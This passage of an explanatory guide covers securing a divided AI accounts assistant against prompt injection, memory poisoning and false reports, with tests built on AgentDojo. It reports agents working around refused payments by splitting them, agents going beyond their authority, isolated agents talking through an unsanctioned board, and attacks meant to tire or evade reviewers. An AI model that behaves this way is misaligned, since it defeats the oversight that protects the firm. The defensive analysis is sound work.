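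### Asking about fewer actions

A person who sees fewer requests may stop more harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer about five actions a day with one that sends about five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second system's reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve". The paper relies on modelling, not a study of reviewers, so it shows how this could happen but not how often.

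In a made-up example, an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are harmful. One reviewer checks them all and, being tired, catches half of the harmful ones. Another checks only the 50 that software ranks as riskiest, which include 4 of the 5 harmful requests, and catches 90% of the harmful ones among them. On average, the second reviewer catches 3.6 harmful requests, compared with 2.5 for the first.

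| | Reviewer sees all 1,000 | Reviewer sees the riskiest 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests seen | 5 | 4 |
| Harmful requests stopped, on average | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Harmful requests approved by mistake | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Harmful requests that nobody sees | 0 | 1 |

Reviewing the shorter list stops 1.1 more harmful requests on average, although one gets through without anyone seeing it. At 38.6 seconds per decision, the median for the screen with a full log, the 50 decisions on the shorter list would take about half an hour, while 1,000 would take almost 11 hours.

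The result depends on the ranking as well as the reviewer. If the 50 requests included only 2 of the harmful ones, the reviewer would stop 1.8 on average, and the firm would do better to show every request. If they included 4, the reviewer would have to catch more than 62.5% of them to stop more than a tired reviewer who sees every request. Counting requests also ignores how much harm each one does, and the one that nobody sees could be the worst.

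An attacker might make a harmful request look routine, so that the ranking keeps it off the clerk's list, or flood the accounts mailbox with odd but harmless invoices to tire the clerk. The firm can limit the number of escalations from any one sender and leave the rest unpaid until someone has time to review them. It can also have the clerk check a few unlisted payments at random. In the made-up case, a random sample of 50 from the other 950 would have only about a 5% chance of including the missed request, so sampling mainly helps the firm learn over several months whether the ranking works.

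### Sorting actions by consequence

A simple way to decide which requests a person should see is to ask how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. AWS recommends three tiers:

- Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically.
- Medium-risk actions run, and the software tells someone.
- High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval.

Under this rule, every payment would need approval, because payments are hard to reverse. The firm can move some into the middle tier by holding them until the end of the day, so the clerk has time to cancel them.

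| Action | What a mistake could cost | Can the firm undo it? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a supplier | Nothing | There is nothing to undo | It runs |
| Pay an invoice that passes every rule | An agreed price for goods that haven't arrived | Yes, until 5 p.m. | The software queues it and sends the clerk a list at 3 p.m. |
| Pay an amount that matches no order | Up to £10,000 | Not reliably after it leaves the bank | The clerk approves it first |
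| Pay an invoice that takes the week's total above £20,000 | Up to £10,000, perhaps as part of a series | Not reliably after it leaves the bank | The clerk and the manager approve it first |

The software has to assign the tier, because an agent that chose its own might label a risky payment as routine. The software also needs a safe default for when nobody answers an approval request. AWS suggests passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe action. For a payment, the safe action is to leave the invoice unpaid until Monday.

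An agent can stay within its tier and still do more than the user wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* also points out that agents look for a workaround when someone refuses permission. If the clerk refuses a £10,000 payment, the acting agent might propose two payments of £5,000. A refusal should therefore apply to the whole invoice, so the software rejects any other attempt to pay it until the clerk reopens it.

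### Letting a model approve routine requests

Some coding agents now use a model to answer most of the requests that would otherwise go to a person. Claude Code calls this auto mode, and Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. It works like this:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can inspect later.
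2. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a fast classifier with instructions to block anything doubtful.
3. If the classifier objects, a slower version reasons about the action and decides.
4. If that version blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

The case for auto mode is that a model doesn't get tired. In the study of 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't fall as sessions got longer. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the study, because people chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier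 work.

An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested auto mode with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, running each ten times. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against the same models without it, so it is hard to tell from this test how much auto mode helps. The results were more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose automatic reviewer reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

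The first argument against using an automated approver instead of a person is that it makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the approver wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it failed to block 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its authority. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A person who made the request would be less likely to misread it.

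A model also can't judge effects it doesn't see. Auto mode's design was among the six that Wu, Chen and colleagues compared with Caper on hidden harm. They used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result may not apply to Anthropic's version. Most of the favourable evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and compared it with people who mostly approved actions without careful review. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

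This makes automatic approval a reasonable choice for a programmer who would otherwise approve everything, especially if they can restore their files. The accounts assistant needs it less, because fixed rules already allow routine payments and only a few unusual ones reach the clerk each week. A model could add a warning to those requests, but the clerk should still decide whether to pay £10,000 for a £4,200 order.

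## Dealing with false reports and an unreliable reading agent

A handoff can satisfy every format rule and still be false. If the reading agent reports £4,800 for a £4,200 invoice, a type check accepts the amount because it is a valid number within the permitted range. An outsider may have taken over the reading agent, or the agent may have misread a blurred scan.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* treats false reports as a different problem from prompt injection because nobody has changed the acting agent's task, though the firm would still lose £600.

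### Checking a report against something else

The simplest remedy is to compare the report with a record that the sender of the email did not help write. The accounts assistant's action check already does this when it compares an amount with an open order. Many firms also compare the invoice with a delivery record, which warehouse staff fill in when the goods arrive. This keeps a firm from paying the agreed price for paper that never came.

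The comparison fails if the record isn't independent. If a clerk copied the order's price from a quote that the outsider had also sent, the order and the invoice would agree, and both would be wrong. Some bills, such as those for electricity or an urgent repair, have no order to compare with. The firm can compare these with earlier bills, which would catch an electricity bill ten times the usual size but probably not one that was 10% too high.

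Another remedy is to use several readers. If three models read the same invoice and each misreads 5% of amounts, at least two will be wrong about 0.7% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement may be much smaller. Extra readers also give little protection against an injection, because the same injected text reaches all of them. Protecting against a dishonest source requires giving each reader a different source.

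Software can combine values from several sources by taking the median, which is the middle value when they are sorted. The shopping agent summarised its review scores this way. The table shows what happens to five scores when an attacker replaces some of them with zeros.

| Fake reviews | Scores | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 | 7.4 | 7 |
| 1 | 0, 7, 7, 8, 9 | 6.2 | 7 |
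| 2 | 0, 0, 7, 8, 9 | 4.8 | 7 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 8, 9 | 3.4 | 0 |

An attacker who controls fewer than half of the scores can't push the median above the highest honest score or below the lowest. This protection ends once the attacker controls half of them. With four reviews, two fakes can turn the scores into 0, 0, 7 and 8, whose median of 3.5 is below both honest scores. A majority vote fails at the same point, since half the votes can force a tie and one more decides the result. Medians and votes are weak wherever one person can easily open many accounts, as on most review sites. They don't help with an invoice amount, because only the supplier knows what it meant to charge.

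Software can also require the reading agent to cite its source. For example, the agent reports "£4,200.00, line 14 of the invoice", and ordinary code checks that line 14 contains that amount. This check catches an invented figure, but not a real figure from the wrong place, such as the supplier's credit limit. It also doesn't help if the outsider wrote line 14.

A verified citation shows only that somebody made a claim. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The statement is evidence that the company said so, but it doesn't establish whether the product is safe. A designer can build this distinction into the handoff by naming the field "amount stated in the email" instead of "amount owed", so that people who write rules later don't confuse the two.

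### When stored text becomes trusted

False reports are more dangerous if the system saves them. The accounts firm decided not to let its agents read notes from earlier weeks. Suppose it changes its mind so that the assistant can remember which suppliers give a discount for early payment. In March, the reading agent processes the outsider's email and saves a note listing the outsider's account number as the paper supplier's new bank details. In April, the acting agent finds that number in the firm's own notes. Nobody sent a malicious email in April, so a filter on that month's mail finds nothing.

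Trojan Hippo, a benchmark for this kind of attack, plants text in an email assistant's memory. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends private data to the attacker when the user later discusses something sensitive, such as their health or finances. In the original tests, attacks on undefended assistants succeeded as often after 100 harmless sessions as at the start.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the split between reading and acting to memory. The system treats only what the user types and exact values that someone has confirmed as trusted. It saves everything else, including all tool results, as untrusted. A quarantined reader can search the untrusted memory but has no tools. The protected agent has the tools and receives only opaque variables from the untrusted memory.

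One of their examples runs across two sessions:

1. The user's assistant searches the web for a dentist. One of the pages contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The software saves the pages as untrusted, and the protected agent learns only that the search has finished.
2. In a later session, the user asks the assistant to email the dentist's phone number to the user's sister.
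3. The protected agent asks the reader to find the number and gets back an opaque variable. It would get the same kind of variable if the reader had found nothing.
4. The agent calls the email tool with the sister's address, which the user typed, and the variable as the message.
5. A confirmation gate stops the call and displays the exact text that would go out, along with its source. If the text is the planted instruction, the approver refuses. If it is the phone number, the approver accepts.
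6. After an acceptance, the software saves a new, trusted copy of the number for use with the email tool. The original stays untrusted.

The reader also has to copy values word for word and cite the stored item they came from. Code rejects any answer that cites an item that isn't in the memory.

Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this design and used the proof-checking program Lean to verify the version for a single user. One property concerns actions. Every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something that someone approved, character for character, for that tool. The other concerns the agent's behaviour. Take two runs that start the same way, with the same typed input and the same random choices, but with different untrusted text in memory. Write D for everything the system displays at the gate and elsewhere, including the approver's decisions,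 and B for everything the protected agent does. The theorem is then

D(run 1) = D(run 2) ⟹ B(run 1) = B(run 2)

Hidden text can change the agent's behaviour only by changing something on the screen. An attacker has to get past the approver, and the log will contain what the approver saw.

### What PerMIT's results depend on

The researchers tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo with several models. These are the results for two of them. The task score is an average over seven kinds of ordinary memory task.

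| Design | Kimi K2.5, task score | Kimi K2.5, attack success | GPT-5.4, task score | GPT-5.4, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary searchable memory, no defence | 68% | 80% | 99% | 20% |
| The same, with sending blocked after any untrusted read | 48% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| PerMIT, approving everything | 91% | 10% | 89% | 0% |
| PerMIT, with an approver that is always right | 91% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
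| PerMIT, with the agent's own model approving | 91% | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| PerMIT, with a small separate model approving | 71% | 0% | 84% | 0% |

Kimi K2.5 did better on ordinary tasks with PerMIT, probably because PerMIT's reader searches the memory more thoroughly. GPT-5.4 had less to gain from a better search and lost about ten points even when every approval was correct.

Most of the protection came from the separation. When the gate approved everything, the success rate of attacks on Kimi K2.5 still fell from 80% to 10%. In many cases the reader had already returned something harmless, so the approving model never saw an attack. The zeros in the last rows are therefore weak evidence of how well a model recognises one. Jiang and colleagues also didn't search for attacks designed to fool the approving models, which they describe as an open question.

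The approving models also wrongly refused many harmless requests. When an agent's own model did the approving, it refused between 3% and 14% of them, across seven models. Two small separate models refused between 5% and 34%, depending on the agent they worked with, and the larger one wasn't consistently better.

PerMIT's approvals are too broad for payments. Each approval is tied to one exact value and one tool, but not to the task, the date or the other values in the call. If the clerk approved "£4,200.00" for the payment tool in March, the assistant could use that amount again in April to pay a different supplier. A firm that used PerMIT for its memory would therefore still need a separate check on each payment, such as Jing's single-use permission for an exact action, which would prevent this reuse.

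In PerMIT, trusting a value also means only that the software has a record of where it came from and who approved it. If a clerk confirms a false price, the software stores it and the gate won't check it again.

### Voting on shared memory

PerMIT can also let users share what they have confirmed. When enough people approve the same stored item, other users' agents can read it without asking again. Each person or agent gets one vote per item. A panel of later users decides disputed items, so one mistaken or malicious rejection can't delete useful knowledge.

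The vote is less safe when an attacker controls some of the voters or when voters tend to make the same mistakes. If an item needs ten approvals and an attacker controls three of the voters, the attacker must fool the other seven. If each of them misses a false item 20% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all seven miss it is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. If all seven run the same model and share a blind spot, that chance could be as high as 1 in 5. In simulations, Jiang and colleagues found that correlated mistakes raised the risk of both accepting false items and deleting good ones. They recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users.

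In live tests with up to 90 agents, none of 12 planted items received enough approvals for general use. The shared memory helped some models with simulated telephone support. With filtered knowledge from 90 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 65% to 80%. It scored 88% with the same community's unfiltered knowledge, so the vote may have removed useful items, although the two collections also differed in length. In banking tasks, where agents could already look up what they needed, the shared memory made no detectable difference.

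The accounts firm can let the assistant remember only what a clerk has typed, so it does not need a vote. The clerk could type the note about early-payment discounts in a minute.

### Channels that nobody planned

Limits on the handoff and the memory work only if the agents have no other way to communicate. Suppose the reading agent can choose the name of each attachment it saves, and the acting agent can list the folder. The reading agent can then send whole sentences in the file names, even if the designer limited the handoff form to 32 bits. Error messages, shared caches and logs create the same problem if one agent can write to them and the other can read them.

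METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

A designer should therefore list every place each agent can write to and every place each agent can read, then remove any overlap except the handoff. Starting a new reading agent with an empty folder for each email removes many of these overlaps. The list must include the components that grant permission because, as Jing notes, separating duties achieves nothing if agents can approve one another's requests. Jing's tests don't cover agents that work together or side channels such as timing, so the low attack rates don't show how well the system would resist either.

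### When the model itself isn't trusted

In the cases discussed so far, the reading agent goes wrong because it makes a mistake or an outsider misleads it. Some researchers have a different worry, that training could give a model goals of its own and that the model would mislead people to achieve them. In this debate, "agent" usually means any system that acts in pursuit of goals. Several researchers have proposed separating the ability to predict or advise from the ability to act.

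The simplest version is the "tool AI" that Holden Karnofsky described in 2012. A tool works out an answer and shows it to a person, who decides what to do, much as a map program suggests a route without driving the car. An accounts assistant of this kind would list the invoices it recommended the firm pay, and the clerk would make every payment.

In Eric Drexler's 2023 open agency model, the whole system can act, but no single model controls it. Some models propose plans, others assess them, people choose between them, and other components carry out limited tasks. This is closer to the divided accounts assistant, but Drexler had the broader aim of getting useful work from very capable models without having to trust any one of them with the whole job.

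In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building the predictor differently from the start. Their Scientist AI has a model of the world, which produces theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It could help scientists with research or act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, so that software could block the action if the risk was too high. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes installing a software patch and the predictor forecasts the consequences.

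Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe two features that are meant to keep the predictor from developing goals:

- Its training data records most text as a claim that someone made. The predictor has to work out separately how likely the claim is to be true, which should discourage it from simply imitating people, including their wish for power or self-preservation.
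- Its training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its predictions. It can forecast that a warning would cause a panic, but it gains nothing in training from causing or preventing one.

The paper also gives a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all possible predictors with about the same training error. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

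Those numbers are invented, because nobody has measured R or C for a real system. R may be small because a serious harm would require many false safety judgements that fit together, and few predictors would make them by accident. C may be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Both arguments are plausible, but the proof depends on these assumptions. The paper also sets out requirements for turning raw text into recorded claims, but it doesn't provide a finished method.

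### Whether tools stay tools

The essayist Gwern Branwen objects that tools come under pressure to become agents because agents perform better. A tool that waits for a person is slower than a system that acts on its own, so a company that removes the person gains an advantage. An agent can also choose what to look up, which experiment to run and what to spend its computing time on, so it may learn more than a system that only answers questions.

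The economic half of this argument looks strong. The accounts clerk who copies 30 correct payments a week from a list will soon ask why the assistant can't make them. Programmers have already moved from approving each of a coding agent's actions to letting software approve most of them.

Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and countries favours systems that act more independently. They see global coordination as the only solution, and hope it will be easier if a safer kind of AI can provide many of the same benefits. They also argue that science doesn't need agents, because probabilistic predictions are enough to design good experiments.

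Using the predictor as a guardrail is more practical, because a company could keep its agents and add the predictor as a check. Drexler's model is a similar compromise, since the system as a whole still acts. But a guardrail that delays or blocks useful work will face the same commercial pressure as a human approver. It may also be expensive to build. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from how leading models are usually trained. The long-term plan for Scientist AI is to train it from scratch.

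Bengio and colleagues explain that someone could also deliberately turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach a goal, carrying out its answer and telling it what happened. They rely on security, further guardrails and the law to prevent this.

### Two different aims

None of these proposals would stop the outsider's email. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude prompt injection, hostile queries and the safety of any agent built around the predictor from their safety argument. Their argument also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A predictor with no goals could still misread £4,200 as £4,800, or treat a convincing forgery as genuine.

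Dividing the accounts assistant offers some protection against a model with its own goals. The limits on the reading agent work the same way whether it reports a false amount because of an injection, a mistake or a plan of its own. The acting agent is a bigger problem, because it has the payment tool and the design protects it mainly by keeping hostile text away. If its goals came from training, it could misuse the tool without reading any hostile text, and only the action checks and the clerk could stop the payment.

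## Measuring protection, completed tasks and cost

Every safeguard in a system of separate agents reduces the number of tasks completed, adds expense or takes up a clerk's time, and some may add little protection beyond what the others provide. To find out which ones, a firm has to run the same work with and without each safeguard. *Multi Agent*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, recommends measuring a simple single agent first, because systems of several agents often do no better.

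### Running the same tasks on three versions

A test of the whole design could go like this:

1. Collect real tasks with known correct results. A few are enough to start. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), its developers began with about 20 queries, because an early change might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%.
2. Write attacks, each with a goal that software can check afterwards. Someone who knows how the design works should write at least some of them.
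3. Fix the tasks, attacks, rules and model versions before measuring anything, as Jing did. Otherwise it is tempting to adjust the test until the system passes.
4. Build an undivided agent, a divided agent with no handoff, and the full design, all with the same model and tools.
5. Run each version on every task, with and without attacks, about five times each. Restore the files, accounts and memory after every run.

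Each combination answers a different question.

| Version | Without attacks | With attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided | How well can the model do the job? | Do these attacks work at all? |
| Divided, no handoff | How much of the job can it do without the untrusted material? | Is there a channel between the agents that nobody planned? |
| Full design | What does the protection cost? | What still gets through? |

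A version with no handoff is worth testing, even though it will often fail. If it does as well as the full design, the tasks never needed the untrusted material, and the test provides no evidence about the handoff. The shopping test of typed handoffs may have had this problem.

For each run, the tester records:

- **Task completion**, including whether the agent finished the user's task while under attack.
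- **Attack success**, with attacks that ended in an approval request counted separately. Reviewers approved almost a quarter of harmful requests even with the best screen, so these attacks aren't all failures.
- **Wrongful refusals**, meaning legitimate tasks that the system blocked or escalated without good reason. Someone has to read these cases, as Jing did before settling on a rate of 11.1%.
- **Human minutes**, including time spent on approvals and repairs.
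- **Tokens**, from which the firm can work out the model's cost.
- **Delay**, from the request to the finished task.

The repeats are necessary because models are inconsistent. As Jing puts it, "a single run is not a measurement".

Running the same tasks on each version also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose the undivided agent completes 90 of 100 tasks and the divided one 85. The divided agent may have failed 5 tasks that the other completed and completed none that the other failed, or those numbers may be 15 and 10. McNemar's test, which Jing used, counts only the tasks that one version completed and the other failed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 0 would happen about 6% of the time, so that result is some evidence of a real loss. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 10 would happen about 42% of the time, so that result is hardly any evidence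 of one.

### How AgentDojo builds and scores its cases

A firm without its own tests can start with AgentDojo, which many of the studies of divided agents used. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated workplaces, each with tools and made-up data such as emails or bank transactions. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying the bill in a certain file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The software puts the attack text in material that the agent has to read for the user's task, in a place where a stranger could plausibly have written it.

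Within each workplace, the benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's goal. This is how 97 tasks and 27 goals produced the 629 security cases in the first version:

| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

After each run, ordinary code checks the agent's answer and the state of the workplace, for example whether money moved and to which account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

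AgentDojo reports three rates. Benign utility is the share of user tasks completed without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything harmful. Targeted attack success is the share in which the attacker achieves their goal. A tester can also try several attacks on each case and count the case as broken if any of them works, which is closer to what a persistent attacker would do.

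In an early test of withholding tools, GPT-4o had to choose the tools it needed before it read anything untrusted, and attacks then succeeded in only 7.5% of cases. But in 17% of cases, the user's task, such as paying invoices, required tools that were also enough for the attack.

The benchmark has since grown, so scores from different years may not cover the same cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* described it in 2026 as having over 900 pairs.

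### What AgentDojo leaves out

AgentDojo's first version gave the agent one task at a time and then cleared its context, so it couldn't detect an injection that takes effect only when a later user request requires the tool the injection needs. Its agents read text but not images. Its three rates don't measure human time, token use or delay.

The supplied attacks are general, and Debenedetti and colleagues intended other researchers to add attacks aimed at particular defences. A new defence that scores well against the supplied attacks still has to be tested against attacks aimed at it, which are harder to stop.

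Several benchmarks from 2026 cover some of the gaps. AgentDyn has longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, according to *StepGuard* (2026). The agent has to plan as it goes, and some of the instructions it finds in other people's material are helpful. AgentDyn is therefore a good test for a divided agent, which may block useful instructions along with malicious ones. Trojan Hippo tests memory across sessions, and Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark tests several agents working together. DecodingTrust-Agent adds other kinds of work, including customer records and finance.

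Where an attack enters the system may also matter. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes an experiment that used two routes of attack on 13 models in AgentDojo's four workplaces to test whether comparisons between models hold up when conditions change. A firm should test every source on its own list, because no public benchmark contains its suppliers' emails.

### How to read a zero

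An attack success rate of zero can mean that the agent couldn't do what the attacker wanted. In one AgentDojo case, the attacker wanted the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. GPT-4o never did both, though it often did one. Testers can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent fails at that too, the case provides no evidence about the defence.

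A zero can also be luck. If attacks succeed at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a zero, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

This is called the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

| Independent runs with no success | Highest compatible rate |
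|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 232 | 1.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Hu and colleagues attacked Twin Agent on bug reports in 232 runs without success. If such attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time, an outsider who sent 50 of them would have about a 48% chance of at least one success.

The limit, though calculated correctly, also applies only to attacks like those in the first test. The attack designed for Twin Agent succeeded in 4.7% of the same cases, well above that limit.

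Repeated runs of the same attack aren't independent either. If a firm tries 20 attacks five times each and none works, it has 100 runs but only 20 attacks. To estimate what share of new attacks of this kind would ever work, it should use 20, which gives an upper limit of 14%. The same caution applies to AgentDojo's 144 banking cases, which reuse 16 tasks and 9 goals.

### What several agents cost without an attacker

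Dividing work between agents can change how well a system performs even when nobody attacks it. Most studies of this effect tested systems that divide work for speed or accuracy and let the agents exchange free text, so their results are only a rough guide to a design that restricts what agents can pass to each other.

Anthropic reported one of the largest gains. In its research system, a lead agent divides a question among subagents, which search at the same time and report back. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The subagents divided up the companies and found the board members, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

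Much of that gain probably came from doing more work. Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variation in results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Its single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so adding the other agents multiplied the cost by almost four. Anthropic considers the design a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and puts most coding in that category.

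Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google, made a fairer comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by giving single agents and groups the same tools, instructions and computing budget. They tested four ways of organising a group on six kinds of task, using nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Claude Sonnet families.

| Task | Success of a single agent | Relative change, best group | Relative change, worst group |
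|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Computer commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change across all tasks and groups was −0.3%. Groups with a coordinating agent are the most similar to a reader paired with an actor. They took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and had about a third as many successes per token.

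Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is a useful warning but not a precise limit, because the calculation uses an estimate whose uncertainty range includes zero. The office work in the table is an exception, and the bug-fixing and computer-command results come from only 20 tasks per combination.

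### How groups of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that six popular multi-agent systems running GPT-4o and Claude 3 failed between 41.0% and 86.7% of the time. Most of these rates aren't directly comparable because they come from five different benchmarks. The researchers read more than 150 records of agents at work and listed 14 kinds of failure. When three people first applied the list independently, their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They rewrote the definitions until agreement reached 0.88.

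*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* attributes 41.8% of the failures in about 200 records to how developers had specified the system and its roles, 36.9% to poor coordination between agents, and 21.3% to missing or faulty checks of the result. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, extends the collection to more than 1,600 records and keeps the same 14 kinds of failure.

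Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't remove all these failures, just as capable people can fail in a badly organised company. That seems plausible for missing checks, since a stronger model can't check information it never receives. The argument is less convincing for agents that ignore their instructions, and the study used models that are now old.

Newer work finds similar problems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists failures specific to communication and allows several labels per case because the causes often interact. The list is based on discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so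 it can help a designer diagnose a failed run but can't show how often handoffs cause failures.

### When a separate reader helps and when it hurts

A separate reader helps most when there is a lot to read and the parts don't depend on each other. In the financial analysis tasks, one agent could study a company's filings while another read the news. A reader also keeps the actor's context short, which helps because models use long contexts imperfectly. An actor that receives three fields from each email doesn't have to find them among signatures and old replies.

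Dividing a task among agents hurts performance when each step depends on the last. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. A group assigned the recipe to one agent, the list of materials to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. Messages between the agents used up the computing budget.

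It also hurts when the handoff loses details. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain this with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the message that another agent makes from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the material it came from. If a supplier writes "please ignore last week's invoice" and the form has no field for that, the acting agent can't recover it.

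Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 models on questions that require several facts. With 500 tokens of reasoning each, single agents averaged 39.0% and agents working in sequence averaged 37.6%. With only 100 tokens, the sequence averaged 36.4% and single agents 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela consider 100 tokens too few for useful reasoning.

The inequality compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M, and real models fall short of both. Tran and Kiela point out that a group of agents may match a single agent if the single agent handles a long or noisy context badly. An injection is an extreme case of noise. The undivided accounts assistant can see both the invoice and the outsider's sentence, and may use them less well than the acting agent uses three fields.

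### Read-only subagents and planning modes

Coding tools already separate some reading from acting. Claude Code passes certain research tasks to a subagent, which the main agent calls as a tool (Willison, 2025). A read-only subagent can search and read files but can't change them. Several can search a large project at once, and the main agent saves context by receiving a short answer instead of fifty files. However, the bug-fixing results of Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that this won't fix more bugs.

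A read-only subagent protects against injections less well than a reading agent with a typed handoff. The subagent usually replies in free text, which may repeat an attacker's words. If it can open web addresses, it can also leak what it reads. Separating the agents adds little protection if the main agent can open the same untrusted files.

The software's settings also affect how well the agents are separated. In the AI Security Institute's Inspect, a "handoff" gives a second agent control of the conversation. By default, the second agent sees the whole history, and its work is added to that history when it finishes, so any malicious web page it read would then be in the main agent's context. Developers can add a filter that keeps only the last message, or make the second agent a tool that receives one piece of text and returns another.

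In planning mode, a coding agent can read but not edit until the user approves its plan. This lets the user correct misunderstandings early. But unlike Dongol's fence, planning mode then gives editing tools to an agent that may have read untrusted text, so an instruction in that text can still influence the edits.

Starting a new agent with only the approved plan would be safer, but the user then has to read the plan carefully, because an agent exposed to the injection wrote it. The new agent also has to read the code it edits, so it is sensible to divide the reading by source. The editing agent reads the team's own code, and a subagent without editing tools reads bug reports and web pages from strangers.

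### Deciding whether to use the accounts assistant

Suppose the accounts firm has built its full design, in which the reading agent only matches each invoice to an open order. The firm handles 30 invoices a week, and paying them by hand takes the clerk 150 minutes. Before testing, the manager sets these requirements:

- The assistant pays at least 85% of genuine invoices without the clerk's help.
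- No attack in the test sends money to an outsider or pays for goods that haven't arrived.
- The clerk spends no more than 45 minutes a week on it.
- The model costs less than £10 a week.

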